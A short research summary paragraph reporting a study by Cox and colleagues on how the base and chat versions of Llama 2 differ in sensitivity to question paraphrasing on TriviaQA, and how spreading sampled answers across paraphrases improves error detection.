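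Cox and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 by splitting the variation in their answers into variation between paraphrases of a question and variation within each paraphrase. The chat version was somewhat more sensitive to wording. With six answers to each of two wordings, 38.0% of its variation on TriviaQA was between paraphrases, compared with 34.0% for the base version and about 17% expected from sampling noise alone. Paraphrasing also improved error detection more for the chat version. Spreading twelve answers over six wordings instead of one raised the AUROC for detecting its errors from 0.792 to 0.836, but only from 0.875 to 0.881 for the base version.
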